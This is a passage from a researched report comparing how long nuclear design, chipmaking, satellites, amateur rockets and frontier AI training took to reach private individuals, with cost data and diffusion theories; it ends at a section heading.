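In early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by the 1970s. Managers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether another country could design a nuclear weapon from published information alone. They gave the job to David Dobson, David Pipkorn and, from 1965, Robert Selden, physicists who had just finished their doctorates. The project, the Nth Country Experiment, ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

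The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no secret documents. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could hint that they were on the right track. After three years they submitted a design. After their last briefing, a senior weapons designer, James Frank, told them that their design would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records, quotes Selden calling the work "truly a do-it-yourself project".

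Knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle, though the experiment covered only design. Building the weapon would have required manual and engineering skills that the physicists never had to learn. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, though a government can hire people of that ability.

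The material is much harder to get. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need about $60 million (roughly $600 million in 2026 dollars) to build plants to produce it, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year to run them. Construction alone would cost about 120,000 times the hobbyist price. America's wartime bomb project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that made the material and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

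Mass production has not helped individuals make nuclear weapons as it did with drones. Nuclear power is a big civilian industry, but the fuel that ordinary power stations buy cannot be used directly in a weapon, and governments license and track it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites and checks countries' records of their nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member countries without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. Exporting countries also restrict sales of nuclear equipment, and the plants are hard to hide because they are large.

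Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Cost is only part of the reason, since many rich countries could have built them and chose not to. There is less evidence about private groups. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had far more money than any hobbyist, also sought nuclear weapons and uranium but failed to get them. In an interview after the September 2001 attacks, Selden said that a terrorist group with great technical ability and a lot of resources could certainly build a nuclear weapon.

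Fissile material is the main barrier to making a nuclear weapon, so a group that stole some would avoid most of the cost. For this reason, the US began paying in the early 1990s to secure nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union. Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted longer than the rules on encryption, GPS or satellite pictures, and they restrict a material that is expensive to produce and that governments can measure.

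### Computer chips

Hobbyists have owned processors since the Altair kit of 1975, but they did not make their own integrated circuits, chips that combine several transistors on one piece of silicon, until 2018. Sam Zeloof, then in high school, made the first by the industry's standard method, a chip with six transistors, in a New Jersey garage six decades after the first prototypes (Hackaday, *First Lithographically Produced Home Made IC Announced*, 2018).

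The method is lithography. The maker coats a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, shines a pattern onto it, washes away part of the coating, and etches or treats the silicon underneath. Repeating this with different patterns builds up the transistors and the wires between them. Zeloof's first chip took 66 steps and about 12 hours.

In 2021 Zeloof made a chip with 100 transistors, using the same ten-micrometre technology as Intel's 4004 processor of 1971, which had about 2,300. *Wired*, quoted in The Loop's *22-year-old builds chips in his parents’ garage* (2022), described a chip with 1,200 transistors, but Zeloof's own account, *Second IC*, explains that these were spread over twelve identical chips on one piece of silicon. Of the first fifteen homemade chips, at least one worked completely and two more mostly worked. Zeloof's transistors therefore came about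 50 years after Intel's, and the lag is longer for a working processor.

Old chip-making tools become cheap. DigiKey's *Coming Soon to a Maker Space near You* describes how Zeloof learned from patents and textbooks of the 1960s and 1970s, and paid $1,000 for a broken electron microscope that had cost $250,000 in the early 1990s. Materials were harder to get. Photoresist could cost $8,000 a gallon, and suppliers would not ship even a sample to a home address. Zeloof tried to make a 1950s version but did not finish. For the second chip, Zeloof paid $45 on eBay for 25 slices of silicon that a factory had already coated with the most delicate layers.

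Making a chip at home was probably easier than the 50-year delay makes it seem. Ready-made chips cost so little that almost nobody had a practical reason to make one, and a determined hobbyist might have managed it in the 1990s with second-hand tools. High prices have since given people a reason. During the memory shortage of 2026, a YouTuber called Dr. Semiconductor turned a garden shed into a cleanroom and made computer memory there. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* (2026) reports it as the first made at home. It had 20 cells, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*, enough to store two and a half letters of text, while commercial memory chips have billions of cells.

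The processor in a top gaming card has about 92 billion transistors, 40 million times as many as the 4004. That is about 25 doublings, or roughly one every two years since 1971. A hobbyist who reproduced the 4004 today would still be about 25 doublings behind, and Zeloof's chip has less than a twentieth as many transistors as the 4004.

The plants have grown too. Engineers credit Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, with the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years:

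cost after *t* years = starting cost × 2^(t ÷ 4)

At this rate, the cost of a factory grows nearly 6,000-fold in 50 years. If a factory cost $3.5 million in 1971, its 2021 equivalent would cost about $20 billion, which is close to the actual cost of one leading factory. Announced sites with several factories would cost more. In 2021 Intel described plans for a $100 billion site with 10,000 workers, and in 2026 Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab, a site in Austin that could cost up to $119 billion.

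Bigger factories made chips cheaper for buyers because output grew faster than cost, but the same growth made the best chips even harder for a household to make. A plant that can make 1971-level chips gets cheaper every decade, as Zeloof's garage shows, but one that can make the best chips of the day keeps getting more expensive. People who want to train AI models at home will therefore probably keep buying their processors from a few very large companies.

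In 2022 Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded a company, now called Fab2, to mass-produce compact chip factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (2026), Fab2's machines draw each pattern directly with a beam of electrons. This avoids making a stencil for every design, but it is very slow. One step on a small chip can take far longer than the industry's best machines need for a whole 300-millimetre wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips. The method suits prototypes and small batches, and could shorten the lag for making simple chips privately, but it would not help anyone who needed large numbers of advanced chips.

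### Buying a small piece of a factory run

With older, simpler chipmaking processes, much of the cost of a small batch is setting up the factory for a new design. Sharing the setup cost among many designs makes each one cheap. Tiny Tapeout, a service that the engineer Matt Venn started in 2022, fits hundreds of small designs onto one chip. Every customer gets the same chip on a circuit board and can switch on their own design or anyone else's.

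In 2023 Tiny Tapeout charged $100 plus shipping to manufacture a design and supply a board, according to *Matthew Venn Launches Tiny Tapeout 3*. A run in September 2025 charged €50 for the smallest space on the chip, €100 for the board and €25 for shipping. More than 1,500 designs have been manufactured since 2022, according to JKU Linz, an Austrian university. One run that closed in November 2025 took 316 designs, including a complete processor that can run a small version of Linux (Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b submitted*). That processor is more complex than anything anyone has made in a garage.

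That run used a 130-nanometre process, which the leading chip companies introduced in about 2001. The lag was about 21 years, less than half the lag for Zeloof's much cruder transistors. It could have been shorter, but chip factories normally made customers sign confidentiality agreements before sharing the process design kit, the technical files a designer needs. Cost was also a barrier, and *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design* puts the traditional cost of a custom chip at millions of dollars. In 2020 SkyWater, an American factory, published its kit for anyone to use. Tim Ansell, then at Google, had pushed for this, and Google paid for free production runs (COSCUP's *wafer.space* (2026)).

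Customers who rent can lose access. Efabless, the company that arranged Tiny Tapeout's production, closed suddenly in early 2025 when its funding fell through. One run was cancelled and another, already at the factory, was unlikely to be finished, though Tiny Tapeout found other ways to make many of the designs. Tiny Tapeout (2025) estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume to return to the old price. German taxpayers paid for one replacement run, on condition that the chips stay in the EU or Switzerland and that customers borrow them for at most two years.

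Ansell has since founded wafer.space, which sells 1,000 finished chips of one design, made in an older 180-nanometre process, for $7,000, a little above the hobbyist price. Tiny Tapeout also uses it. The chips take months to arrive, however. Tiny Tapeout expects those from the run that closes on 7 December 2026 to reach customers in June 2027.

### Satellites on other people's rockets

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Within a few months, a group of amateur radio operators on the American west coast was discussing a satellite of its own, and a rocket carried OSCAR 1 into orbit on 12 December 1961, four years after Sputnik.

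The members built OSCAR 1 in their basements and garages from donated materials. According to The Hindu, they spent less than $100 of their own money (about $1,100 in 2026 dollars). The satellite weighed 4.5 kilograms, compared with Sputnik's 84, and was slightly curved to fit the space left for it on the rocket. It sent the word "HI" in Morse code, and more than 570 amateurs in 28 countries reported hearing it (ARRL's *50th Anniversary of OSCAR 1* (2011)).

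The rocket belonged to the US Air Force and was launching a military satellite anyway. The group got its place on board through talks that also involved the American Radio Relay League. Inverse describes OSCAR 1 as the first private spacecraft and the first to share another satellite's launch. Otherwise, the amateurs would have had to pay for a rocket that only two governments could build.

Sharing rockets became routine after 1999, when two Californian professors proposed the CubeSat, a satellite built from standard ten-centimetre cubes. Rockets can carry dozens of them in standard dispensers. But most CubeSats belong to universities, companies and governments, because they still cost too much for one person. In 2026, SpaceX charged roughly $7,000 a kilogram on its shared launches, with a minimum order of about $350,000, so small customers go through brokers, who add their own fees. Launching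 even a one-kilogram cube costs more than the hobbyist price, and building and testing it usually costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Individuals can afford a small share of a rocket launch. In 2011 Zac Manchester, a student at Cornell University, offered people satellites for $300 each, made from a single circuit board the size of a cracker. The first batch burned up in 2014 before its carrier released it, but a second carrier released about 100 in 2019. Tiny Tapeout customers have shared both a chip factory and a rocket. In November 2025 one of the service's chips reached orbit on a pocket-sized Hungarian satellite launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 (Tiny Tapeout's *TT06 Development Kit*).

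### Amateur rockets

In 1944 Germany's V-2 became the first rocket to reach space, which is usually defined as starting at the Kármán line, 100 kilometres up. By October 1946 the US Army was firing captured V-2s from New Mexico, and one carried a film camera to 105 kilometres, according to Space Daily's *In 1946, a captured Nazi V-2 rocket launched from White Sands* (2026).

In 2004, 60 years after the V-2, an American amateur group called the Civilian Space Exploration Team reached about 116 kilometres. The lag for one person is longer still, because the group had many members and sponsors and spent far more than $5,000. Students at the University of Southern California reached space in 2019 and set the current amateur record in October 2024, when their 150-kilogram rocket Aftershock II reached about 143 kilometres (Bathurst (2024), *USC Student Rocket Group Shatters International Amateur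 Space Record*). In April 2026 the same group's Daybreak reached 101 kilometres, carrying equipment for student teams at three other universities (Bathurst (2026), *Students Design and Build a Rocket to Carry Payloads to Space*).

These rockets burn solid fuel. The V-2 used liquid fuel, which requires a more complicated engine, and amateurs are much further behind with it. The amateur record for liquid fuel is 19 kilometres, which students at the University of Waterloo in Canada set in August 2026 (University of Waterloo's *Waterloo’s student rocketry team breaks a world record* (2026)).

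Reaching orbit is much harder than reaching space. Aftershock II peaked at about 1.6 kilometres a second and then fell back, but a satellite has to travel sideways at nearly 8 to stay up. Gravity and air resistance raise the total that the rocket must supply to about 9.4. The fuel needed grows exponentially with that speed:

launch mass ÷ mass left when the fuel is gone = e^(speed supplied ÷ exhaust speed)

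A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second must weigh twice as much at launch as it does without fuel to make a short trip to space that requires about 2 kilometres a second. To reach orbit, it must weigh about 23 times as much. Nearly all of its launch weight then has to be fuel, so rockets drop empty stages on the way to orbit.

The smallest rocket to put a satellite into orbit is Japan's SS-520, which weighed 2.6 tonnes and reportedly cost a few million dollars. It carried a satellite of about three kilograms in 2018. SpaceX became the first company to reach orbit with a privately developed liquid-fuel rocket in 2008, 51 years after Sputnik. *Private German rocket makes history, reaches orbit from European soil* (Wall, 2026) reports that Spectrum, built by the company Isar Aerospace, became the first to reach orbit from Europe in September 2026, although Russia has long launched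 satellites from a site in its European part.

American law also doesn't class a rocket as amateur if it can go higher than 150 kilometres, only about seven kilometres above the present record. Launching such a rocket requires the kind of licence that companies get.

### Owning the plant or sharing it

| Capability | Institutional date | Individuals using someone else's plant | Individuals with their own equipment |
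|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | 1945 | never | never |
| Rocket reaching space | 1944 | not applicable | 2004, by a sponsored team |
| Satellite in orbit | 1957 | 1961 | not yet |
| Own chip design at 130 nanometres | about 2001 | about 2022 | not yet |

Sharing equipment cut the delay between institutions and individuals to four years for satellites, but only to about two decades for chips. The radio amateurs needed one favour from an air force with spare room on a rocket, whereas the chip designers needed a factory to publish its files and someone to pay for the first production runs. An owner's willingness to share can therefore matter as much as the cost of the plant. Millions of people use electricity from nuclear power stations, but no owner will share a nuclear weapons plant with private customers.

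The amount of the plant that a job requires also matters. If the cost is divided by use, then

cost of a share ≈ cost of the run × fraction of its capacity used + cost of serving one customer.

A Tiny Tapeout design uses a small fraction of a factory run, and OSCAR 1 took up a little spare room on a rocket. Sharing helps much less with training a frontier AI model, because the job occupies most of a facility for months. Pooling home computers would not change the amount of work required.

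Whether individuals can own a plant depends on the smallest one that can do the job. For leading chips, the cost of that plant has doubled every few years, so households fall further behind even as their own equipment improves. For orbit, physics sets a minimum size that does not grow, and cheaper manufacturing could in principle bring the cost down from $5 million to $5,000. That would take a century if the cost halved every ten years, and launch prices hardly fell between 1970 and 2000. Plants for nuclear material also have a minimum size, but they would remain off limits at any price as long as governments keep enforcing the controls.

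## How long were the delays side by side, and what explains the differences?

Amateurs put a satellite into orbit four years after Sputnik, but an amateur rocket did not reach space until 60 years after the V-2. The table lists these delays and twelve others, ordered by institutional date. An asterisk marks a capability that would have cost one person more than the hobbyist price on the date shown. People who assembled a kit or bought parts count as users, because factories had already made the difficult components.

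| Capability | Institutional date | Hobbyist date | Lag in years | Main obstacle | Using or making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket reaching space* | 1944 | 2004 | 60 | cost, engineering skill | making |
| Computer as fast as ENIAC | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | price of a processor | using |
| Nuclear weapon* | 1945 | never | none | nuclear material | making |
| Satellite in orbit* | 1957 | 1961 | 4 | a place on a rocket | making |
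| Satellite pictures with one-metre detail | about 1965 | about 2000 | 35 | cost of the satellite, US licensing | using |
| Chip with 1971-level transistors | 1971 | 2021 | 50 | materials, skill, little reason to try | making |
| Public-key encryption | 1973 | 1992 | 19 | home computers, a usable program | using |
| GPS accurate to about 20 metres | 1978 | 2000 | 22 | price of receivers, then blurring | using |
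| 3D printing in melted plastic | about 1989 | 2009 | 20 | no open design, patent | using |
| Drone with GPS route and live video | 1994 | 2009 | 15 | price of sensors | using |
| Software-defined radio | 1994 | 2005 | 11 | price of hardware | using |
| One trillion operations a second | 1997 | 2008 | 11 | price of processors | using |
| Factoring a 512-bit number | 1999 | 2009 | 10 | price of computing, software | using |
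| One preset CRISPR edit | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | ready-prepared materials | using |

Some of these dates could reasonably be set differently. The lag for a trillion operations a second is 16 years at the precision ASCI Red used, and 23 if the hobbyist's machine must also match ASCI Red's memory. Ready-made drones came four years after home-assembled ones. The GPS entry starts in 1978, when the US had four test satellites in orbit, enough to fix a position for part of each day. People who accepted 100-metre accuracy could buy a receiver in 1990, twelve years later. The chip entry would need a caveat if Sam Zeloof's second-hand equipment cost more than $5,000 in total.

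The median delay is about 20 years, counting the nuclear weapon's delay as the longest. The other delays range from 3 to 60 years. The median rises only to 21 if the later dates are used for drones, the ENIAC-class computer and the trillion operations, or if all three asterisked capabilities are treated as never having arrived. But the median is a poor guide to any particular technology, because five of the fourteen capabilities took eleven years or less, and four took at least 35 or never arrived.

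### Using, making and size

The ten capabilities that individuals use have a median lag of 17 years. Most of those they make took far longer. The satellite is the exception, but the US Air Force supplied the rocket. Somebody who had to pay for both satellite and launch would have waited until about 2019, 62 years after Sputnik, when a batch of Zac Manchester's $300 satellites reached orbit.

Size explains part of this. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly 112 technologies spread within countries. Small, cheap, simple and standardised ones spread fastest. Technologies bought mainly by individuals spread faster than those bought by firms, but the order reversed among technologies of similar unit size. Individuals therefore seem to adopt quickly because the things they buy are small, and they have no such advantage with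 large ones. No combination of technology and country characteristics accounted for more than 32% of the variation in speed.

The obstacle listed in the table is often the last one removed, and it may not have caused most of the delay. For example, blurring of the signal explains at most ten of the 22 years for GPS, and American rules explain at most about eight of the 35 years for satellite pictures. Except with nuclear weapons, most of the delay was spent waiting for equipment to become cheap or for somebody to work out a practical design.

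### Are the delays getting shorter?

They appear to be. The seven oldest capabilities have a median lag of 35 years and the seven newest have a median of 11.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, report a similar fall for countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies, from spinning machinery to 4G, in 139 countries. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a particular country, and estimates it from how use there later grew. The paper reports that the lag fell from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to about 15 for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match the paper's detailed results, where the only two inventions after 2000, 3G and 4G, have average lags of seven and two years. It is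 closer to the average for all the listed technologies invented from 1950 onwards, which is about 17.

These lags are a poor guide to how quickly technologies reach private individuals. A country counts as having adopted a technology once any organisation there uses it, such as a hospital or a state airline. Kidney transplants reached countries after 14 years on average, but they are still done only in hospitals.

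The delays have also fallen unevenly. Solar power took 56 years on average and electric cars took 37. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter based on the same data, attributes the slow start of electric cars partly to their need for charging stations and grid capacity. The steepest decline is among inventions made after 1990, but those are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one technology.

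Two selection biases make technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. One comes from leaving out technologies that never spread. Fink and colleagues, for example, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. The table of hobbyist dates has only one "never", but it could have included others, such as orbital rockets and modern chip factories, which no individual has.

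The other bias comes from including recent technologies only if they have already spread. A capability first demonstrated in 2013 cannot have a completed lag of more than 13 years in 2026. Suppose that lags of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 years have always been equally common:

| Institutional date | Lags completed by 2026 | Average of completed lags |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 25 years |
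| 2000 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 years |
| 2013 | 5 | 5 years |

The average falls by four-fifths although nothing has become faster. Statisticians call this right truncation. According to *Tricked by Truncation*, it can also make marketing researchers think that customers influenced one another's purchases when they did not.

The hobbyist dates have the same problem. The table includes CRISPR kits, with a lag of three years, but leaves out gene drives because no amateur is known to have made one. Scientists demonstrated gene drives soon after CRISPR editing.

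A fairer test is the share of capabilities that reached individuals within 20 years, counting only those at least 20 years old. Two of the seven from before 1975 did (the satellite and encryption), as did five of the six from between 1975 and 2006. GPS, the sixth, missed by two years. But all four capabilities that individuals make, rather than use, are in the older group. Among those that individuals use, the count is one of three before 1975 and five of six afterwards. This suggests a real improvement, but nine cases are too few to prove it.

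Comparing machines of the same kind gives a less dramatic result. Private individuals matched ENIAC after 30 years, the CRAY-1 of 1976 after a little over 20, the CM-5 of 1993 after about 19, and ASCI Red after 16 at equal precision. The lag for computing speed shortened considerably between the 1940s and the 1970s, but much less after that.

Studies of household purchases also find faster uptake, but its causes may not continue. Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) covers 31 electrical products that Americans began buying between 1923 and 1996. According to WIPO's summary, the time from limited use to near saturation had roughly halved by the 1980s. But rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic changes and differences between the products explained almost all the variation, and Van den Bulte found no trend beyond that.

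Greene and colleagues estimate that the median time for a technology to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual level fell from 44 years for technologies commercialised in 1743 to about 7 years for those commercialised in 2011. They used only the 1,750 of 5,990 records that were good enough to estimate a growth speed, which probably over-represents fast-growing technologies among the recent ones.

Personal computers are a counterexample to the idea that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) calculates that they took 24 years to go from 10% to 75% of American households, compared with 12 years for radio and nine for television. The essay attributes such differences to technologies coming in waves. Early electrical goods spread slowly because few homes had electricity, and later ones spread quickly because the wiring was already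 there. Hobby drones and software radio likewise came late in the electronics wave and could use existing parts and computers. If this is right, a technology that needs a new kind of industrial plant could spread slowly at first, even though recent gadgets spread quickly.

### Who gains: Cronin's open revolutions

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that individuals and small groups are gaining power as technologies spread. Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2019) divides technological revolutions into open and closed ones. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* explains that elites could restrict closed technologies such as radar and nuclear weapons because they required large investments, were hard to develop and were secret. In an open revolution, technologies spread through ordinary commerce to professionals, hobbyists and consumers. Cronin dates the present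 open revolution to about 1993, when the US government began sharing many technologies from its own research, and compares it with the late nineteenth century, the time of Marconi's radio and Alfred Nobel's dynamite.

Governments can also share a technology they once restricted. The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret after adopting it in 1948, but later supplied it to allies, several of which manufactured it. Criminologist Boyd Brown recounts this history from Cronin's book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021).

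The hobbyist dates support Cronin where a product is on sale. All five capabilities with institutional dates after 1993 reached individuals within 15 years, though truncation partly explains this. Cronin's historical periods fit the dates less well. Radio amateurs got their satellite into orbit in 1961, in the middle of the century Cronin describes as closed. Chip-making was a commercial industry with published patents and textbooks, yet hobbyists took 50 years to reproduce its 1971 technology.

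Cronin thinks secrecy, capital and technical difficulty kept technologies closed. Secrecy seems to have mattered least. GCHQ's secrecy about public-key encryption delayed public access by only about three years, and three young physicists designed a workable nuclear weapon from open publications. Capital and technical difficulty explain the long delays much better.

Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist in the same discussion, lists accessibility, low price and simplicity among Cronin's conditions for rapid adoption. These conditions help identify what may spread next, but they don't explain why drones became cheap and rockets did not, because "cheap and accessible" is close to a definition of having reached individuals. Another reviewer, Deborah Avant, objects that the same features make a technology useful for both violence and good purposes, and that new technology can strengthen abusive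 governments as well as their opponents.

### Who gains: Horowitz's money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's account is less favourable to small actors. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz gives the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield. Few countries have followed because carriers are so expensive and hard to operate.

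According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz considers nuclear weapons, by contrast, very expensive but organisationally easy to adopt, and therefore likely to widen the gap between major powers and everyone else. When an innovation is cheap but organisationally disruptive, newcomers can gain on established powers, which have more habits to change.

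Cost fits the hobbyist dates well. Of the three capabilities that individuals could not have for the hobbyist price, two need a rocket and the third needs an industrial plant for nuclear material. A private person can adopt a cheap product immediately, without having to persuade an organisation, which agrees with Karpathy's point that inertia slows large institutions. But making things usually takes more organisation than one person has. The first amateur rocket to reach space, for example, had a large team and sponsors behind it.

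Horowitz's two factors do not explain every delay. PGP was free and a single person could install it, but individuals had to wait for somebody to write it. The blurring of the GPS signal limited accuracy even for people who could easily afford a receiver. Cronin's emphasis on who controls a technology explains the GPS case better.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli also dispute the evidence for extending Horowitz's theory beyond states. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups and concluded that older ones were less likely to adopt suicide bombing because they were less flexible. In a later reply to him, *Authors' Response* (2015), Gilli and Gilli point out that the study counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if it had dissolved long before. Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic had formed after the September 2001 attacks, so the result may reflect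 the period more than the groups' flexibility. After allowing for how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, Gilli and Gilli found no statistically significant effect of organisation in seven of nine models. They accept that organisational problems limit the spread of drone warfare, which takes far more than owning a drone.

In a 2018 article, Horowitz applies the argument to AI and expects computing costs to hold back those who create advanced algorithms much more than those who run finished ones.

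## How close to the AI frontier can one person get today?

In 2012, computing costs kept few people from creating a leading AI model. Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, trained that year's best image-recognition model, AlexNet, on two gaming graphics cards in a bedroom at his family's home. By 2026, a company could spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing. One person could still retrain models several years old or run newer ones that companies had released.

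### How frontier training left the home

Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters, with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each when new, or roughly $1,500 for the pair in 2026 dollars. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which gave each program five guesses at the main object in a photograph, the Toronto team's entry failed on 15.3% of the pictures and the runner-up's on 26.2%. The lag between institutions and individuals was therefore zero, although Krizhevsky depended on academics elsewhere who had spent years collecting and labelling the photographs.

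Households could nearly keep up for another couple of years. In 2014 researchers at Oxford University trained one of that year's best image models on four $1,000 Nvidia cards in two to three weeks. Language models soon needed much more computing power. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, took a month on eight cards. GPT-2, a year later, took a week on Google chips that rented for a total of $256 an hour, and GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020.

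OpenAI spent a total of $30 million on computing in 2017, according to a Bloomberg headline in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, is growing about fourfold a year. At that level, Anthropic spends about as much every hour as it cost to train GPT-3.

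Only part of that money goes into training one model, since companies also pay to answer customers' requests and try out ideas. Experiments used most of OpenAI's computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, is a good fixed point of comparison because several people have trained equivalents and published the cost. The later runs in this table all used a rented computer with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

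| Run | Date | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, on Google chips | 2019 | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| Andrej Karpathy's reproduction | July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, Karpathy's later program | October 2025 | 12 hours | about $290 |
| nanochat after improvements | January 2026 | 3 hours | about $73 |

Nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from start to finish. In *nanochat*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that four hours and $100 of rented computing trained a model that could hold an almost coherent conversation. Nanochat ranks contributors by how quickly they can match GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. Random guessing scores 0, perfect answers score 1, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Karpathy calculates that the cost of matching GPT-2's score fell about 600-fold in seven years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Faster chips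 and better training methods both contributed.

A household can now train GPT-2 without renting GPUs. The January 2026 run used the equivalent of about 24 hours on one H100. A top gaming card is perhaps a third to half as fast, so it would take two to three days. Even with the 2024 method, a gaming card from that time could have finished in three to four weeks, so the lag for training GPT-2 was at most five years.

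### Training a small model in 6.7 seconds

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight H100s as fast as possible. The target is the level of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, a twelfth as many as the full model. Contestants measure that level by loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text:

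loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The target loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4%.

The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), which classified the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Most of the gain therefore came from other researchers' published work.

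Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rates the four contributions as fairly shallow, but not noticeably different from recent human ones.

In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Herman Brunborg (2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, down from the previous record of 39.9 seconds. That 83% cut was a slightly larger percentage reduction than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. Renting eight H100s for 6.7 seconds costs less than five cents.

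Brunborg's method takes advantage of repetition in text. A small model that sees a quotation once or twice in training rarely memorizes it. Brunborg therefore used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that came next. The model receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For instance, the table can supply "bleed" after "If you prick us, do we not".

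The test text included passages from Shakespeare, *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that each appeared only one to five times in the table's source text. Without hints, a model's loss on such passages was 3.4 to 4.6, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 1 to 3%. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, equivalent to a probability of 83 to 97%. Most of the overall improvement came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

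The method may help large models much less. A frontier model has many more parameters and trains on far more text, so it has probably already learned much of what the table contains. Predicting the usual ending of a familiar sentence also does little to help a model solve a new problem. More generally, METR points out that the largest efficiency gains have come from methods that work better as models grow, so tricks that help only at small scale probably won't transfer.

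Some speedrun ideas do carry over to large models. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the contest's third record, later helped train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Large models can use lookup tables too. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes one of about 29 gigabytes in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters.

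### From GPT-2 towards GPT-3

In September 2026 Hugo Vergnes trained little-lm, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, in 43 hours on rented chips for $998. That is about $23 an hour, close to the price of the eight-H100 computer that Karpathy used. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes another small model, whose developers paid for it themselves. That project's next stage needs a few thousand H100-hours, which would cost about $9,000 to $12,000.

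Reaching GPT-3's level costs more, but it is now feasible. *Speedrunning GPT3*, a 2026 conference paper, presents CloverLM, a model with 4 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tests it matches OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The main training run took about 1,600 hours on Nvidia's B300 chips and cost between $5,600 and $10,000, depending on the rental rate. The researchers combined known methods, including arithmetic on four-bit numbers, and claim no technical novelty.

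A B300 probably trains models five to ten times as fast as a top gaming card. Two of those gaming cards, at a little over $10,000, would need roughly six months to a year to repeat the run. By that estimate, training a model of GPT-3's quality became possible on home-scale equipment about six years after OpenAI did it, though at more than twice the hobbyist price. But the comparison with GPT-3 is based on multiple-choice tests, and a model with so few parameters very likely stores fewer facts than GPT-3 did.

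Little-lm cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as CloverLM's main run, so its abilities probably fall between GPT-2's and GPT-3's. That puts it at least six years behind the frontier. Scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing scores 25%, give an idea of how much models have improved since. According to Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, which a well-funded French company released in 2023, scored 18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85% in 2025. Little-lm would probably do no better than guessing.

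### Go, where individuals caught up

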